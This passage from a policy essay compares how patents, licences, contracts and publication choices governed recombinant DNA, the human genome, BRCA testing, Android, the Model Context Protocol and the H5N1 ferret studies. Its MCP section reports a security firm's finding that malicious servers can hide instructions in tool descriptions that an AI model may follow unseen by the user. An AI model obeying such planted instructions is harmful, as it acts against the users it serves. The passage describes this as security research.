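Stanford's patent offered a possible way to close the gap, because companies would need a licence and Stanford could attach conditions to it. The university's administrators took the danger seriously. In May 1976, Reimers described the potential risks of recombinant DNA work as ranging from innocuous to cataclysmic in *Letter from Niels Reimers to Recombinant DNA Process File S74 43* (Reimers, 1976). A few weeks later Robert Rosenzweig, Stanford's vice president for public affairs, asked the NIH whether universities should patent these inventions at all. He argued in *Office Memo from Robert M. Rosenzweig* (Rosenzweig, 1976) that nobody would be debating the risks if the expected benefits were not so large.

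Berg, the leading advocate of caution, was upset to find his own university, Stanford, seeking a patent on the technique. People could suspect that Stanford wanted other researchers to hold back while it secured its claim. *Making Dollars out of DNA* (Hughes, 2001) treats this controversy as one of the forces that shaped the patent.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked scientists, companies and public interest groups for their views that autumn. Its *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) summarises the replies. The options ranged from discouraging patents altogether to letting the government approve every licence and demand compliance with the guidelines. All respondents agreed that the country needed common standards. Most industrial respondents could accept compliance as a licence condition, but several said it could only be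 temporary and that the guidelines would need changes before they suited factories. Others pointed out that universities had no means of inspecting their licensees, though one respondent thought universities should enforce the condition anyway.

In January 1977 the Commerce Department offered to process gene splicing patent applications faster, partly to encourage companies to follow the safety standards. Members of Congress objected, and the department suspended most of the scheme in March. A committee of federal agencies recommended a national law instead, and a bill went to Congress, but no such law passed.

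Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, replied to Stanford in March 1978 that universities could go on patenting such inventions but could license them only to companies that promised to comply with the containment standards. He had warned in his own analysis that this was not an adequate substitute for legislation.

Reimers had drafted a stricter clause, which required licensees to follow the guidelines and send the government evidence that they were doing so. According to Reimers, the NIH did not want to become an enforcement agency, so Stanford softened the clause to require only that companies make efforts to comply, "or something like that". He was speaking about twenty years later, without the wording in front of him. His account is compatible with Fredrickson's letter, in which Fredrickson asked for a promise but did not assign anyone to check it.

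Stanford proposed binding companies to the safety rules, but only a weak version of the idea reached the licence, and it came late. Companies will not pay for a non-exclusive licence until the patent is granted, because until then they can use the invention freely. The first licences therefore date from 1981, five years after the guidelines appeared and after the NIH had relaxed them.

| Instrument | Whom it could bind | From when | What a violator risked |
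|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Institutions with NIH funding | 1976 | Loss of research money |
| Ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts | Laboratories in the city, including private ones | 1977 | Action by the city |
| Stanford's licence | Companies that used the method commercially in the United States | 1981 | In principle, loss of the licence |
| Proposed federal law | Everyone in the United States | Never passed | Nothing |

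Even the stricter clause would have had weaknesses. Stanford could have punished a company only by cancelling its licence and suing, which would have cost the university royalties and put a doubtful patent at risk. A company could also have moved the work abroad, where Stanford had no patent. The NIH believed that pure research did not infringe a patent, so a company might not have needed a licence for its experiments until it had something to sell.

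Grant conditions were stronger, but researchers broke those too. In 1977 scientists at UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and *Science* reported the breach that September. In that case there was at least an agency that could receive complaints. The safety licences that Bruns proposed for nanotechnology would have raised the same problem of who checks compliance.

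There is little evidence that the softened clause changed what companies did. Many said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, and they had good reasons of their own, including fear of lawsuits and of the legislation Congress was considering.

### Celera and the public genome project

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, began in 1990. In 1996 its members agreed to put new sequences on the internet within a day, for anyone to use. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a rival company, Celera, which planned to finish sooner and sell access to the results.

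Celera published its draft in February 2001 and restricted its use by contract. Academics could view the data and download limited amounts but could not pass it on, and companies had to negotiate a licence to use it. The public project continued sequencing, and once it had sequenced a gene that only Celera had held, anyone could use the public version instead. By the end of 2003 this had happened to all of Celera's genes, so its control of any gene lasted about two years at most.

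In a 2013 study, the economist Heidi Williams used this accident of timing to compare 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced before the public project with genes that had been public from the start. For each gene, she counted the later scientific papers about links between it and a disease or other trait, and checked whether anyone sold a diagnostic test based on it. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced both later research and products by about 20% to 30%.

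The main worry about this comparison is that the public project may have sequenced the genes scientists cared about most first. Williams therefore controlled for how much had already been published on each gene. She also followed individual genes over time and found that research on a Celera gene rose after it entered the public domain. Years later, total research on these genes still lagged behind research on the public project's genes. Two years of restricted access is a short time, but scientists who had begun with freely available genes had little reason to return to Celera's.

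Her estimate compares Celera's genes with the same genes in the public domain from the same date. Without Celera, the public would have got some sequences later, and the estimate does not account for that delay. Competition from the company probably also hurried the public project, which finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original target. Celera funded a great deal of sequencing in the hope of selling the data, so Schumpeter's argument for monopoly profit has some force here.

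A study of laboratory mice produced findings similar to Williams's. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*, Harvard patented the "oncomouse", a mouse that carries a cancer gene, in 1988. DuPont controlled the rights and asked researchers for a share in any products they developed. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH negotiated agreements that let academics use this mouse and another DuPont technology on much easier terms. Fiona Murray and colleagues found that research building on the affected mice then increased, and that much of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had not worked with those mice before.

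### Patents on genes

Many of the genes the two projects sequenced were also patented. The NIH had tried to patent gene fragments in the early 1990s, over the objections of James Watson, the first head of its genome project. By 2005 American patents claimed about a fifth of human genes. Williams's first study gave reason to expect that these patents had also held back research.

Bhaven Sampat and Williams tested this in a 2019 study. They found that companies and universities had applied for patents on genes that already looked more valuable, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would mislead. They therefore compared genes in successful applications with genes in rejected ones. In a second test, they used differences between patent examiners, some of whom grant more applications than others. Chance largely determines which examiner gets an application, so genes that went to lenient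 examiners were more likely to be patented for reasons unrelated to their value.

Neither test showed that patents had any important effect, on average, on later papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the one from Celera's restrictions.

The most plausible explanation for the different results is that Celera restricted access to the sequence itself, while patents did not. A scientist without access to Celera's data had nothing to work with. A patent application has to disclose the sequence, and the patent office publishes most applications after eighteen months, whether or not it later grants them. Both groups of genes in Sampat and Williams's comparison were therefore equally open to read. They differed only in the owner's right to sue, and owners seldom sued academics. Surveys from those years suggest that few biologists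 even checked for patents before starting a project.

The result is also an average that includes many patents nobody tried to enforce, so the effects could still have been serious where an owner tried.

### Myriad's breast cancer tests

Myriad Genetics, a company that grew out of the University of Utah, enforced its patents on two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. A harmful mutation in either gene raises a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer from about one in eight to more than one in two. Some women who carry one have their breasts or ovaries removed as a precaution, so a false positive on a test for these mutations can lead to needless surgery, and a false negative can lead to a cancer that might have been prevented.

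In 1990 Mary-Claire King, then at Berkeley, showed roughly where BRCA1 lay. Myriad and its partners isolated the gene in 1994 and later patented both BRCA1 and BRCA2. In the late 1990s the company sent warning letters to other laboratories that offered tests, including one at the University of Pennsylvania, and those laboratories stopped testing. For more than a decade Myriad was the only commercial supplier of the full test in the United States. A woman who wanted a second opinion on her result before surgery could not buy one from another American laboratory.

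Outsiders nevertheless found a serious gap in the test. Myriad read the genes letter by letter, a method that can miss the loss or duplication of a long stretch of DNA. In 2001 researchers at the Institut Curie in Paris reported a large deletion in an American family whose Myriad test had come back negative. In 2006 King's laboratory reported on 300 people who had tested negative on the commercial test but came from families with many cases of breast or ovarian cancer. About 12% had a large deletion or duplication in BRCA1 or BRCA2. Myriad introduced an additional test for these mutations that year, but many patients had to pay extra for it.

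This is good evidence for the error-detection claim, with a qualification. King and the French researchers could find the gap because the gene sequences were public and Myriad tolerated academic research. Myriad's patents did not stop this research, which fits Sampat and Williams's result, but they did stop rival laboratories from selling a better test in the United States. Such competition might have corrected the problem several years earlier.

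It is less clear that the patents raised prices. Myriad's full test cost more than $3,000, but in 2010 Robert Cook-Deegan and colleagues found that tests for inherited colon cancer, which several laboratories offered, did not differ much in price for a similar amount of sequencing.

In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that nobody can patent a natural human gene merely by isolating it, although edited DNA made in a laboratory can be patented. Within hours, competitors announced their own tests, one priced at $995. Myriad sued two of them over its remaining patents and lost. By 2015 a start-up was selling a test of 19 cancer genes, including BRCA1 and BRCA2, for $249. Much of the price drop came from cheaper sequencing machines, which would have cut costs anyway, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass the savings on.

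Myriad kept an advantage after the ruling because it had data that other laboratories lacked. Many people carry a rare variant in these genes that doctors can't classify as harmful or harmless without seeing it in other families. Myriad had tested about a million people and had stopped contributing its findings to the public database in 2004. It said that only about 3% of its tests gave an uncertain result, while laboratories without its records reported much higher rates. Geneticists began to rebuild the missing data in a public archive by asking clinics for copies of Myriad's reports with the patients' names removed.

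## Android and the Model Context Protocol

Myriad kept its lead after losing its patents because rivals lacked its data. Google publishes the code of Android, the operating system on about 80% of the world's smartphones, but has kept its lead through an app store and contracts. By contrast, Anthropic wrote the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to other software, and handed it to a foundation a year after publishing it.

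### What Google published and what it kept

In 2005 Google bought the company that had started Android, and in 2007 it began offering the system to phone makers free of charge. It publishes the source code of each new version, so anyone may download it, change it and sell phones that run their fork. Since 2025 Google has done all Android development privately, so outsiders see the code only after Google has finished with it.

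The published code covers a phone's basic features but not Google's own apps and services, as the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018) explains. The most important of these is the Play Store, which accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices. Phone makers told the Commission they needed it, partly because customers cannot lawfully install it themselves. Developers write for the system with the most users, and users choose the system with the most apps, so a new app store has little to offer either group at first.

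Google also kept some application programming interfaces (APIs) out of the published code. These are ready-made functions that an app can call on, for example to show a map or deliver a notification, and many apps malfunction without them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026), Google did not dispute that the gap between its own APIs and the published code grew throughout the period the Commission examined, 2011 to 2018. Anyone could still copy Android, but copies became less useful each year as the gap widened.

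There was also a legitimate reason to keep functions out of the published code, since Google can update its own services on almost every phone without waiting for the manufacturer. In 2015, by contrast, Joshua Drake of the security firm Zimperium reported serious flaws in the open part of Android that handles video. Google accepted his fixes within days but could not install them on other companies' phones, and Zimperium estimated that 950 million devices were vulnerable.

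### How the contracts steered phone makers

A phone maker that wanted the Play Store had to sign an agreement to pre-install Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. Before signing, it had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that failed Google's compatibility tests. This promise, the anti-fragmentation agreement, covered all the company's devices, including those without Google apps. A company that sold even one model with an incompatible fork therefore risked losing the Play Store on all its others.

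Google also shared its advertising revenue with some phone makers and network operators, on condition that they did not pre-install a rival search engine. Until 2014 some of these agreements covered a company's entire range of devices. Google gradually replaced them with device-by-device agreements.

When Amazon looked for companies to build phones and tablets running Fire OS, its own fork of Android, six of the largest phone makers refused, telling Amazon that accepting would clearly breach their agreements with Google. In 2012 Acer called off at the last minute the launch of a phone running Aliyun, a system made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba said Google had threatened to stop working with Acer on Android. Google considered Aliyun an incompatible version of Android, which Alibaba denied.

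### The European case

FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the European Commission in March 2013. In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for using Android to protect its search engine. The Commission said it had no objection to the open source model or to Android itself.

Its best evidence on pre-installation was a comparison with Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In 2016 people made more than 95% of their searches through Google on Android devices, but less than 25% on Windows phones, where they had to download Google's app. The few people who still used Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people do, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by taste alone.

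The calculation of the fine shows what was at stake. The Commission took 11% of Google's search advertising revenue on Android devices in Europe in 2017, multiplied it by about 7.52 years, and added another 11% as a deterrent. If $S$ is that revenue in billions of euros, then

$$0.11 \times (7.52 + 1) \times S \approx 4.34, \quad\text{so}\quad S \approx 4.6.$$

Google therefore paid a little less than one year's revenue for practices that had lasted seven and a half.

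In September 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. It rejected the finding that the payments covering a company's whole range were an abuse in themselves, because the Commission had overstated how much of the market they covered, made four errors in testing whether an equally efficient rival could have matched them, and refused Google a hearing on that test. The court still counted Google's revenue agreements as part of the background, because between 2011 and 2016 they ruled out a rival search app on more than half of the Google Android devices sold in Europe.

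Google also disputed that it was dominant. The Commission put Google's share of the market for licensable phone operating systems outside China at more than 95%. It concluded that Android's open source licence did not constrain Google enough to offset this position, and the General Court agreed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court largely confirms the Commission's decision* (2022).

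The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026, more than thirteen years after the first complaint. Google had argued that the Commission should have compared what happened with what would have happened without the contracts. Google said phone makers would have avoided forks anyway, because it licensed its APIs only for compatible phones. The court held that the Commission did not need such a comparison when it had other evidence of harm. The court also declined to re-examine why Fire OS failed, since it hears appeals only on points of law.

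The court did not say whether Google's economic argument was right. If it was, the contracts mattered less than the apps, and the Commission's decision was unlikely to change much, because it banned the contracts but left Google in control of the Play Store and the APIs.

### Google's defence

Google responded in 2018, in *Android has created more choice, not less*, that free Android had widened competition. It pointed to more than 1,300 brands selling over 24,000 devices at every price. Phone makers could install rival apps next to Google's, and users could add others. Google also noted that 89% of respondents to the Commission's market survey agreed Android competes with Apple's iOS. The company repeated in court that free Android had brought cheap phones and kept pressure on Apple, according to the Associated Press' *Top EU court dismisses Google appeal of $4.5 billion antitrust fine*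 (2026).

This is largely right as a description of the phone market. A small manufacturer could never have paid for its own operating system, and Apple does not license iOS. But because phone makers could not switch to iOS however bad Google's terms became, Apple put little pressure on Google's dealings with them. Their customers could switch, but iPhones cost more, and a buyer would lose apps and data. Google would lose little even when a customer did switch, because Google Search was already the default on iPhones. Free Android thus increased competition among phones while protecting the search business that funded it.

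Google argued that open platforms without common rules fragment into versions that cannot run the same apps. This had happened in the 1980s, when computer makers turned AT&T's Unix into a series of incompatible products. The Commission accepted that Google could set technical rules for devices that carried its apps, and objected only when the rules also applied to devices that did not. The General Court thought Google could have protected its reputation by reserving the name "Android" for compatible phones. Google said this would not be enough but, in the court's view, offered no detailed evidence.

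### What changed afterwards

Google changed its European contracts in October 2018, while its appeal was pending. Lockheimer (2018) announced in *Complying with the EC's Android decision* that companies selling phones with Google's apps could now also sell phones running forks of Android, and could license the Play Store without Search or Chrome. Google would charge for this license because pre-installed Search and Chrome had helped to pay for Android. Press reports put the fee at up to $40 a device.

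The new freedom has had little visible effect. No large phone maker has since built a successful European business on a fork by choice. The Next Web (2018) pointed out that forks had done poorly everywhere except in China, where most Google services are banned. Chinese companies run their own app stores on top of the open code. Android's openness spread a valuable capability to them without Google's permission, and it led to fierce competition among them in the one large market where Google's apps were absent.

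In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, so Google could no longer license its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei kept using Android's open-source code, but it lost most of its phone sales in Europe over the next few years. Losing Google's apps does not explain the whole decline, because US limits on Huawei's chip supply also contributed from 2020.

Both examples support Google's claim that the apps mattered more than the contracts, which is awkward for a company accused of monopoly. In December 2023 an American jury found, in a case brought by the games company Epic, that Google held an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps.

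### What MCP standardises

An AI application such as a chatbot or coding assistant is much more useful if it can read a company's files, search its database or add a meeting to a calendar. Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of application and tool. Connecting 10 applications to 200 tools would take up to 2,000 connectors. If everyone follows one protocol, each application and each tool needs only one connector, or 210 in all.

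Under MCP, the owner of a tool or data source writes a small program called a server. When an application connects, the server sends a list of its functions, with a description of each in ordinary language and the required request format. The AI model reads the descriptions and picks a function, the application sends the request, and the server runs the function and returns the result. The same server works with every application that follows the protocol.

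Anthropic began MCP as an internal project and published it in November 2024, with code for building servers. OpenAI, its closest competitor, adopted it in March 2025. By the end of the year ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the coding tool Cursor all supported it. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million downloads a month of the main software kits. Download counts include repeated downloads by automated systems, so they are a poor measure of the number of users, but adoption by Anthropic's rivals is good evidence of the protocol's success.

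These rivals could use MCP without asking Anthropic for a licence, carrying its products or promising to avoid other protocols. Each could have written a replacement within months, because the protocol is short and most of its value comes from servers other people built. Anthropic therefore had little power to abuse, and it needed competitors to adopt the standard for it to be useful.

### Who decides on changes

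In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also hosts Linux. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, and OpenAI and Block also contributed projects to it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed the three founders among its eight top-tier members, along with Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. According to the technology news site The Stack, each top-tier member paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects".

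That influence does not extend directly to the wording of the protocol. Anthropic said that MCP's governance would not change and that its maintainers would keep making the decisions. Under the rules at the time, anyone could propose a change, a group of core maintainers from several companies decided on it, and the lead maintainers, who came from Anthropic, could veto the result. So the transfer ended Anthropic's ownership of the project but left its employees with a veto over the text, at least at first. The transfer would give a company that distrusted Anthropic some protection, though less than the word "neutral" in the announcements suggests.

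Whoever decides on a protocol's next version can create a lot of work for everyone who uses the current one. In July 2026 the maintainers issued what the Agentic AI Foundation calls the largest change to the protocol since its launch. Servers no longer track an ongoing session with each application, which makes it easier to spread heavy traffic over many machines. Operators whose servers relied on sessions had to redesign them and rethink their security.

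The foundation also hosts Agent2Agent, a protocol Google designed to let AI agents communicate with one another. Two rival companies have thus put their standards under the same foundation, which would have been difficult if either had insisted on keeping control.

### Flaws in MCP

Outsiders began finding security weaknesses in MCP, including some in its design, soon after it became popular. The first version had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting. The maintainers added one in March 2025, but security engineers objected that it forced every server to also act as its own login service. The next revision, in June, separated the two jobs. Public criticism of the published specification led to a correction in about three months, whereas the critics of Dual_EC_DRBG waited six years.

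A second weakness, which cannot be fully fixed, is that a malicious server can hide instructions in the descriptions of its functions, as the security firm Invariant Labs showed in April 2025. The AI model reads these instructions and may follow them, while the user typically sees only a short summary. The protocol advises applications to distrust descriptions from unknown servers and to ask the user before acting, but it cannot enforce this, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

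Most of the flaws were ordinary programming mistakes in particular servers and tools, and repair times varied widely. Anthropic took about two months in 2025 to fix a testing tool that let a malicious website run commands on a developer's computer. It took about six months to finish fixing its example server for Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. It never fixed a flaw that the security firm Trend Micro found in its example server for databases, because it had already stopped maintaining that server. By then people had copied the code more than 5,000 times, and each copy needed its own repair.

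People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported that the official software kits would run any command in an application's settings, which left some products built with the kits open to takeover. Anthropic considered this expected behaviour and held that developers should check the settings themselves. Both positions are defensible, but the check is more likely to be missed if thousands of developers must each add it than if one maintainer does.

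### Control points compared

Each case has several places where one company could control what others do, and the published text is only one of them.

| Control point | Android | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The current text | Anyone may copy and change it | Anyone may copy and change it |
| The next version | Google decides | Maintainers from several companies decide, with a veto for Anthropic's staff when it gave the protocol away |
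| What makes it useful | The Play Store and Google's APIs, which only Google can license | Servers, which anyone can write |
| The route to users | The Play Store, on nearly every Android phone outside China | Each AI company's own application and its directory of servers |
| Contracts against forks | Yes, in Europe until 2018 | None |

MCP could come to resemble Android in how servers reach users. Anthropic's directory for its AI application, Claude, listed just over 75 servers in December 2025, less than 1% of the public total. Users can often connect to other servers by hand, but most people choose from the list in front of them, as they do with pre-installed search apps. If one AI application came to dominate, its owner could favour its own tools in the directory or charge for a place, and the open protocol would not prevent it. Whether that happens depends mostly on competition between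 AI models.

Private additions are the other danger. Google's APIs made the open part of Android less and less useful. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced its own way for MCP servers to show buttons and forms inside ChatGPT, and a server written for these features would not have worked fully elsewhere. Within about two months OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to close this gap by working on a shared extension. They had no obligation to do this, and a company with Google's market share might not have done it.

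Openness limits an owner's power only if users can realistically leave. They need the right to sell a fork without losing access to something else, and access to whatever makes the product useful, on terms the owner cannot change for rivals alone. If compatibility matters, someone who does not compete with the users should own the name and run the tests. Repairs also have to reach the copies people use, which usually means paying someone to maintain them.

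These conditions are much easier to agree on early. Anthropic gave its protocol away when the protocol was a year old and still needed support from Anthropic's rivals. The Commission began investigating Android when it already dominated the market, and by the time the last appeal failed, Google had been able to collect advertising revenue from Android for well over a decade.

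## The H5N1 bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups wanted to publish work that might help someone make a pandemic flu virus. Google and Anthropic could issue new versions of what they had published, but correcting a scientific paper doesn't make readers forget the method. Nobody was protecting a market, so the dispute was about whether the benefits of publishing, including error detection, outweighed the danger of proliferation.

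### Two studies and a request to withhold details

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people, mostly those who handle poultry. By 2011 it had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, though doctors had probably missed many mild cases. It rarely spread from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so easily.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both funded by the NIH, each made modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Both groups were looking for genetic markers that public health laboratories could watch for, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a property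 it lacked.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and alarming headlines followed. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. The journals' editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse.

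In December the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It worried mainly about deliberate misuse and, at least at first, less about accidents in laboratories that copied the work, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Selected scientists would still receive the full papers, as National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains. The advice was not binding, but NIH accepted it and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* says that there was no precedent for withholding the results of an approved public grant after scientists had submitted them.

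### The moratorium and the board's reversal

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The pause lasted a year, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the researchers ended it when the conditions for resuming had been met only "in some countries".

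The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people, mostly flu scientists and health officials, to Geneva in February 2012. They preferred to see both papers published in full after a delay. Many people had assumed that Fouchier's virus was both airborne and deadly, but the authors explained at the meeting that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, and heard a classified security briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further clarification, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The US health secretary accepted this advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

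Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the speakers at the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. NIH denied the accusation.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government held that Fouchier also needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States. European export rules cover dual-use technology as well as goods, and the government counted instructions for modifying a listed virus as technology. American officials had reasoned similarly about PGP's source code.

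Fouchier replied that the rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. He threatened to publish without a licence, then applied under protest and received one within days, in late April 2012. Erasmus went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government, but in July 2015 an appeals court set the ruling aside because Erasmus already had its licence and no longer had a legal interest in the case, so the courts never settled whether a scientist needs a licence to publish. The government had demanded the licence after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had spoken about them in public, so a refusal would have kept only the details secret.

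### Arguments for publishing

The majority of the board gave surveillance as a main reason for recommending publication. If health officials know which genetic changes help H5N1 spread among mammals, they can look for them in samples from birds and people and respond sooner. Kawaoka thought this argument persuaded the board. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes him explaining that circulating viruses needed very few changes to spread this way. Lewis, Millett and colleagues, in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), add that every change in Fouchier's virus already existed somewhere in nature, though never all in one strain.

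Members also hoped that the findings would help governments choose strains for vaccines and decide how much vaccine to stockpile. They worried about international cooperation too. Surveillance depends on poorer countries sharing virus samples, and in 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing because it feared it could not afford the vaccines companies would make from them. If the United States had shared useful results with only a chosen few, other countries might have done the same.

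Scientists need a full account of the methods to check a surprising result. The correction about the ferrets is some evidence for this, because outsiders' questions cleared up a serious error. But this happened before publication, in meetings where people saw the unpublished data, so the episode supports wider review more than it supports publication. Once people knew about the experiments, they also questioned the laboratories' precautions. In February 2012 Canada required its highest level of containment for any such virus, one level above that of the laboratories where Fouchier and Kawaoka had worked.

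Redaction also required someone to decide who could have the missing pages, and a secure way to send them. No such system existed. The board urged the government to build one quickly, but the government never publicly set one up.

### Arguments for withholding the details

The minority thought that Fouchier's revised paper would let others misuse the work in the near term. The majority had concluded that the viruses were not both highly pathogenic and airborne, but the minority thought the same data showed that the airborne virus might be as harmful to people as the natural one. If the minority was right, publication could give somebody the means to start a pandemic, and nobody could take the information back. The majority's conclusion depended on no virus having both properties, so the board advised against adding any information that would help someone combine them.

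The minority also doubted the benefits. They argued that wild viruses might evolve in ways the laboratory work had not shown, and that health officials who concentrated on the published changes could miss more important ones. They also argued that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

Even well-meaning readers could do harm if they repeated the experiments and had an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, estimated this risk from past laboratory infections. They put the chance that one laboratory working for one year with a virulent, transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1%. If publication led ten laboratories to work on such viruses for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be

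$$1-(1-p)^{100},$$

or about 1% for the lower value of $p$ and 10% for the higher one. Fouchier answered in 2015 that the precautions in his own laboratory made an infection there so unlikely that one would take billions of years. The two estimates differ so much mainly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied together the assumed effects of his safeguards. People who make one mistake often make others at the same time, so multiplying probably gives too low a figure. The estimate from past infections may be too high for the best laboratories, but publication would not reach only the best.

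In December 2019 an air hose came loose from a trainee's protective hood in Kawaoka's laboratory during work with ferrets and a transmissible H5N1 virus. Nobody fell ill. Although the laboratory had published its methods, the university did not tell NIH about the accident until two months later, and most people first heard of it from the journalist Alison Young in 2023.

### What people did with the findings

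In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled an inventory of worrying genetic changes in H5N1, partly from the ferret studies. In 2014 its scientists described using the inventory to assess viruses from Cambodia, where human cases had jumped from 3 to 26 in a year. Laboratories still compare new H5N1 samples with such lists.

That is a real benefit, but it is hard to say how much the two papers added. Earlier research had already identified some of the changes on these lists, and markers are unreliable predictors. The 2009 pandemic flu virus, for example, lacked a change that scientists had long regarded as a sign of adaptation to humans. Nothing in the papers suggested that dairy cows were at risk, but H5N1 got into American herds, probably around the end of 2023, and spread for months before anyone tested them. By spring 2025 it had infected about 70 Americans,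 nearly all of them through animals. The delay in testing fits the minority's complaint about surveillance better than the majority's hopes. H5N1 vaccines do not seem to have depended on the papers either, since the United States had begun stockpiling them years earlier.

Nobody has publicly reported an attempt to use the papers to cause harm, but this is only weak evidence that publication was safe. A state weapons programme would be secret, and a group that tried and failed might never attract attention. Pandemics are also rare, so even a reckless decision to publish would probably have been followed by fourteen years without a resulting pandemic.

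### The offence-defence balance of knowledge

People who find flaws in software usually publish them after warning the software's maker. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain that other fields can't simply copy this practice because the offence-defence balance differs from one kind of knowledge to another. They wrote the paper because AI researchers had started to borrow the arguments for disclosure.

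For software, Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosure often favours defenders, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write one within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely.

Knowing how to make a pathogen doesn't mean knowing how to stop it. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, despite decades of research. Shevlane and Dafoe think it could count in favour of publication if an effective treatment can be developed fairly quickly. Nuclear engineering is their clearest example of knowledge that favours attackers, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Locks are somewhere in between. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths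 accused him of irresponsibility.

The effect of a publication also depends on who reads it. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. In an invented example, publication raises a beginner's chance of success from 0% to 1%, a competent group's from 5% to 50%, and a leading state laboratory's from 90% to 95%. Publication can therefore make a difference even if, as researchers often say, the strongest attacker would have succeeded anyway.

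The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's five considerations to the H5N1 papers.

| Consideration | Typical software flaw | H5N1 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have got the knowledge anyway? | Often | A strong state laboratory probably would, a smaller group probably not |
| Can they use it? | Sometimes with little skill, once somebody has written an attack program | Only with skilled virologists and a specialised laboratory |
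| Will more people work on a defence? | Usually, starting with the software's maker | Some, though flu experts already knew of the threat |
| Is there an effective fix? | Usually a complete one | Vaccines and drugs that reduce illness but might not stop a pandemic |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Often by automatic update | Only after months of manufacturing and billions of doses |

The last two rows give the strongest reasons against publication. In the 2009 pandemic, American infections peaked in October, before most of the vaccine had arrived, even though scientists had known how to make flu vaccines for decades.

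The second row is more reassuring, because terrorists have found biology difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 but used a harmless vaccine strain. Skilled people can also be dangerous, though. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

Either group could have argued that withholding its own paper was pointless because the other would publish. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a board that advises a whole field, but a single country would find it harder to act on the answer. In May 2013, after a year of argument about this kind of work, a Chinese group published experiments in *Science* with hybrid flu viruses that spread between guinea pigs.

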